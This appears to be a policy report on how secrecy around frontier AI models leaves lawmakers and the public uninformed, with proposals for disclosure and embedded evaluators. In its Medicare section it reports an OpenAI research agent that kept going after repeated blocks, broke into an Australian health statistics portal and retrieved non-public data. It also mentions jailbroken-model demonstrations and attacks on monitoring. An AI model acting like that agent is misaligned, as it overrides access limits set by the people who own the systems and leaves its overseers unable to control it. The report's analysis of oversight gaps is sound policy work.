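Congress has held closed meetings about AI throughout 2026, and not all were classified. On 18 March, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) says they discussed how others can copy advanced systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, which the public learned about from a leak eight days later, but outsiders can't tell whether Clark mentioned it.

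In late April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on their new models in separate classified sessions (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026). By then Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for more than two weeks. A demonstration of jailbroken models that could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing also shook members. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, called what he had seen "very scary". The demonstrators only had to type in questions for a short time, so his surprise apparently came from never having seen a model without its safeguards and had little to do with classified test results.

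By the autumn, senators were still asking for basic information. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, requested a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Party leaders already receive some of the most sensitive intelligence, so Schumer either had not heard enough about the tests or wanted his colleagues to be briefed too. Bernie Sanders arranged a separate bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Curi's *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026).

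The unpublished testing framework was another obstacle. Officials briefed a handful of companies on it and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking how much the industry had influenced it, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. Some companies therefore probably knew more about the government's testing rules than most legislators. Neither the administration nor a developer has to reveal that a review took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so.

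Closed meetings can leave the public uninformed even when nothing in them is classified. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that the Senate released no comprehensive record of Schumer's nine closed "AI Insight Forums". They believe several AI bills failed partly because this secrecy kept the press and the public from understanding the need for them. That is hard to prove, since Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. But they are right that outsiders couldn't check what technology executives told the senators.

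### Tools that Senate staff may not use

The Senate causes some of its own difficulties. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), its staff may use three chat products, from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, but the official in charge of the chamber's cybersecurity has not approved any coding agents or similar tools. An aide could therefore use an approved chatbot all day and never see a model complete a long task on its own, although anyone can buy a tool that does so.

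Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry policy group, complained of "lawmakers writing rules for technology they, in many cases, never even used". He thinks the security argument is often a pretext, though his group has an interest in friendlier rules. The Senate does have secrets to protect, and an agent that can read an office's files could leak them. But the Senate could let staff try agents on a separate computer with no Senate data, which would teach them a good deal at little risk.

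The House has approved tools from more companies, but only for particular uses. Many people in Congress use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes lawmakers and aides who use chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Someone who uses a chatbot only to edit a press release may not know that a similar model can break into a simulated company network.

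Lack of time is a problem too. In AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, a trainer of congressional staff says many have fallen behind because their calendars are full and the technology moves quickly. Publishing more test results, as Senator Budd wanted CAISI to do, would not help an aide who has no time to read them.

### What outside researchers could check

Researchers usually need a developer's permission to study a restricted model. Anthropic accepts applications for Mythos 5.2 from security teams and life scientists, but a political scientist studying persuasion might not qualify for either programme. Governments outside the main testing agreements have similar trouble. Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic in October on evaluation methods and incident response, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the agreement gives the country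 no priority access to unreleased models.

Without access, researchers can read a claim but can't repeat the test, as with OpenAI's mathematics model and the flaws reported under Project Glasswing.

METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are the best available test of how much this matters. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration was close to the figure already published in a system card, so outsiders who believed that figure were not far wrong. But they could not have known this without METR's visit.

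Testers with good access have made larger errors. UK AISI had tested unreleased models from both leading companies, yet it did not expect GPT-6.2 Astra to solve the Zero Energy simulation. The test had a setup error that may have made it easier, but more access to existing models would not necessarily have corrected the institute's forecast.

### The Medicare breach

Governments can also miss what a model has done to their systems. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so customers might never have seen this behaviour.

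The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (quoted in Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
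| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency had an email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

Everyone may have been unaware of the breach for more than half of these 97 days. Australia's own systems did not detect it, and OpenAI found it only when it reviewed 50 petabytes of records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

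OpenAI then kept the information to itself for about a month. It told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). During that month, Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and by Marles's account did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has since admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, also said that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. That may be true, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the analysis later.

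The company finally emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. News of the incident, one of the most relevant of the year, took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Classification played no known part in the delay, which happened because the message sat in the wrong inbox and the agency that received it spent days confirming the flaw.

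Australia's parliament later got an unusually full account. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at a hearing in Sydney in October, but Altman did not (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to make companies report such incidents by a deadline. Until that becomes law, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

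The Australian breach revealed more about risk than about capability. Anyone who followed the Hugging Face attack already knew that OpenAI's agents could break into real systems. The Australian case showed that they had also done so during an ordinary research task, and that OpenAI could overlook such a breach for weeks.

### Comparing the causes

Several explanations fit at least some of these errors, but they make different predictions.

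| Cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People with access judge much better | Strong for incidents and hacking, weak for general ability |
| Speed | Insiders are surprised too, and long forecasts do worst | Fits the coding forecasts and Zero Energy |
| Tests that top out | Even testers can't tell how much better new models are | Fits late 2026, but not the coding forecasts |
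| Marketing | People overrate new models | Fits some launches, but not forecasts that were too low |
| Lack of attention | People are surprised by published results or public tools | Fits parts of Congress |

Secrecy and speed affect forecasts differently. If undisclosed models are two months ahead and the time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, an outsider will underrate the best model's horizon by a factor of about 1.4, however far ahead the outsider is forecasting. Someone who assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months makes an error that grows. After *t* months, the forecast is too low by a factor of

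2^(*t*/4.2 − *t*/7)

The two errors are equal at five months. Using the wrong trend causes an error of a factor of 2.2 at one year and almost five at two years. A legislator writing a law that takes effect in two years would therefore gain more from knowing the right growth rate than from seeing today's secret models. This assumes that the faster trend continues, which is uncertain, especially for real work.

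Tests that are too easy to measure the strongest models, such as ExploitBench and METR's current tasks, became a bigger problem during 2026. Releasing an undisclosed model's score on such a test would reveal little about its capability. But scores on the coding test were still well below the maximum when the experts underestimated progress on it, so the test's difficulty can't explain their mistake.

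Marketing normally leads people to overestimate AI capabilities. It may also lead some people to underestimate them, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims that they have started to ignore accurate ones, but the surveys don't measure this.

The speed of AI progress and lack of attention explain the known errors about general ability better than secrecy does. The experts' forecasts were low even where a few weeks' delay could not have mattered, and some members of Congress were surprised by things a private citizen could have shown them. Secrecy better explains what people don't know about hacking ability, government testing and accidents inside companies. An Australian official could have read every published benchmark in August and still not have known that an OpenAI agent had broken into Medicare's portal.

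## Proposals for showing capability without spreading it

Most proposals for reducing the secrecy around frontier models would give information to people who have promised to keep it confidential. Government agencies or chosen evaluators would know more, but the public might learn nothing. Whether a proposal helps the public depends on who receives the information and what they may publish.

### Telling officials about undisclosed models

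The America First Policy Institute estimated that undisclosed models are about two months ahead of disclosed ones. It wants officials to learn about a model as soon as it matches or beats its developer's best existing model, even if the developer never plans to sell it, and suggests three ways to make sure they do.

| Option | What the company would provide | Who would get it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
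| Extend the voluntary framework | Access to the model | Agencies that carry out Executive Order 14409 | As soon as the model matches the company's best |
| Require access | Access to the model, by order of the president | NSA, Treasury and other agencies | As soon as the model matches the company's best |
| Require or invite reports | Benchmark scores, computing power spent on undisclosed models, security weaknesses | NSA, Treasury, CAISI and others | Regularly, for example every month |

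Extending the framework would be easiest. The order already lets companies ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, and officials could announce that they need access to the model to answer. A company could still decline to ask. Compulsory access would solve that problem and also reach companies whose models the government currently can't examine at all, but the institute doesn't name a law that would let the president demand it. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is one such company. It has never released a model, so it has never had a planned release to trigger a preview.

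The institute wants the NSA's classified benchmark to determine which models qualify, so that companies can't argue about definitions. But companies don't have the benchmark, so a developer would have to hand over its model to find out whether the requirement applied. Models also improve throughout training, so "at or above the company's best" could cover every saved copy from a successful run. Officials would probably have to rely on the company's own hacking tests to decide which copies to examine.

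Access also creates a security risk, because a copy on a government system is another copy that spies could steal. Monthly reports would not require moving the model, but attackers could use a leaked list of a company's security weaknesses.

The reports would have to be frequent. Suppose each model stays undisclosed for 60 days and models appear at random times between reports. With a report every 30 days, officials would know about a model for 75% of that time, on average. With a report every 90 days, they would know for only 33% of it, and a third of the models would be public before the next report was due.

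Stix and colleagues propose that companies share information even earlier, in a system card written before staff start using a new model. Cleared employees and relevant government agencies would read it. This would delay the company's own work, but they suggest that the government could offer access to energy and better security in return. The America First Policy Institute's voluntary option includes no such incentive.

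### What the public would gain

The public would learn nothing from any of the institute's options. The institute estimates that officials and the public are now both about two months behind the companies. With immediate access, officials would catch up and the public would still be two months behind. If testing also delayed the release by 30 days, the public would be three months behind.

The public also wouldn't see a model's score on the NSA's benchmark. Even if the NSA told the developer the score, the developer probably couldn't publish it in a system card.

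Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a drug trial, a review of an AI model could help foreign spies decide which files to steal. But it shows that the public can learn from a government review if the rules provide for it. The monthly reports could include an unclassified page giving the number of undisclosed models and their lead on a public benchmark.

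### Outside assessors for a secret test

The Federation of American Scientists wants someone other than the NSA to check the classified test, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation's October 2026 plan would have the Defense Department give this job to federally funded research and development centres, which are independent organisations that do research under long-term government contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors review cloud services for the government.

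The centres have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and resources but considers this manageable. But access lasts only 30 days, so an extra week of testing would use almost a quarter of it. Every additional tester could also leak the questions.

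Capture is a harder problem, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays these centres. The federation counts their working relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but an assessor that found the NSA's threshold badly chosen would be criticising part of its main customer. The centres would probably be good at catching technical mistakes but poorly placed to object if officials kept an embarrassing result secret.

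In the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on an organisation's function. A water company that couldn't get access to a model could then check whether it qualified. Attackers could also use the criteria to guess which organisations have powerful models, but this is a small drawback when developers already name some of their partners.

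### What companies could publish about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose four categories of information about the models that do sensitive internal work, such as AI research, safety testing and producing training data. The proposal covers models that the public can also use, because these may have unusual powers inside the company.

| Category | What a company might disclose | Main risk |
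|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and coding, differences from public models, share of computing used | Rivals learn its strategy and speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, time that models work unsupervised, share of training changes that experts review | Rivals copy its methods |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and attempts to defeat it | Attackers or misbehaving models learn what to evade |
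| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how the company handles incidents | The company avoids looking for problems it would have to disclose |

The public would get a general summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. Some information, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, could come out after a short delay. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to an extra section in system cards, because system cards appear only when a company releases something and might never mention a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

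For companies unwilling to disclose everything, they suggest starting with four subjects: the bad behaviour the company monitors for, its safety measures, the share of changes to its training process that human experts review, and how far internal models differ from public ones in important areas. Only the last concerns capability, and a company could answer that its internal model is "somewhat stronger at hacking". The list should also include benchmark scores, because a score on a public test reveals no attack method. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that the best models may soon be too good for the tests they recommend.

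Outsiders would find the reports hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic for a model that no outsider has heard of. Companies can also make honest mistakes. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

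### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company can check what it reports. METR tried a limited version of this early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

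In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

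The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks but also make it harder to compare the companies' unreleased models.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The company wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design.

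Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's first results, which came out on 5 November. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could at least see what kinds of evidence were missing.

The visit still produced information the public could not have got from Anthropic alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, although Anthropic had already published an estimate that it was.

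Some evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The public particularly needs independent results on biological threats, because ordinary users can't test for them.

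Money can also make evaluators less independent. Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from offending Anthropic than a nonprofit that funds its own work.

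OpenAI announced its programme of embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The evaluators will have less freedom than employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule that Apollo may publish information from employee conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

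Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls short of what Altman promised.

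Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened staff are less likely to tell an evaluator about a model that isn't on the official list.

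Evaluators also need time to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported this limitation.

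Even with better terms, OpenAI's first phase might reveal little about capability. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, all four projects study whether models behave as intended or whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None is meant to measure how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic's programme has already produced an estimate of how fast capability is growing, so it is more directly relevant to what the public knows about the frontier.

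### Summaries with a publication date

The government could publish unclassified summaries of its test results and withhold the sensitive details. Senator Budd's office came close to requesting this when it asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". But the request set no deadline, and officials could say indefinitely that publication wasn't yet possible.

Executive Order 13526 already requires officials who classify information to choose a date or event for its declassification, with ten years as the default if no earlier date is clear. A model's score would have little practical use after ten years, so officials could instead choose, for example, 90 days after the model's general release.

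Software security offers a precedent. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used programs, normally gives a program's maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began publicly naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw to its maker, without describing the flaw. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for evaluators similarly include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed limit would stop that time from growing into permanent secrecy. Some weaknesses in encryption take years to repair, so for those the agency could publish the summary on time and keep the method secret for longer.

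If officials had to publish a summary of every test by a set date, they couldn't release only the reassuring results. The main drawback is that developers take part voluntarily, so a company that expected a bad result to become public might refuse the test. Then neither the public nor officials would learn anything. Guaranteed publication would work better if testing were compulsory or if government customers insisted on it.

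UK AISI's Zero Energy test, a simulated attack on a company network, shows how much a summary can safely include.

| Subject | What the summary could state | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached | GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in 12 of 12 runs | The weaknesses it used and the order of its steps |
| Difficulty | The network had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded | The network's layout and the test's solution |
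| Uncertainty | The true success rate could be as low as 74%, and a setup error started the model further inside the network than intended | Instructions for reproducing the attack |
| Version tested | A pre-release copy with weaker safeguards than the product | Ways around the product's safeguards |

The number of runs matters. If a model succeeds in all *n* independent runs, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

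0.025^(1/*n*)

This gives 74% for 12 runs but only 29% for 3 runs. The summary "succeeded every time" could describe either result.

The case for publishing the cost of an attack is less clear. UK AISI reported a median of $168 per run, which might encourage a criminal. But defenders need to know whether thousands of people could afford such an attack or only a few governments. An agency worried about publishing the exact figure could say "a few hundred dollars".
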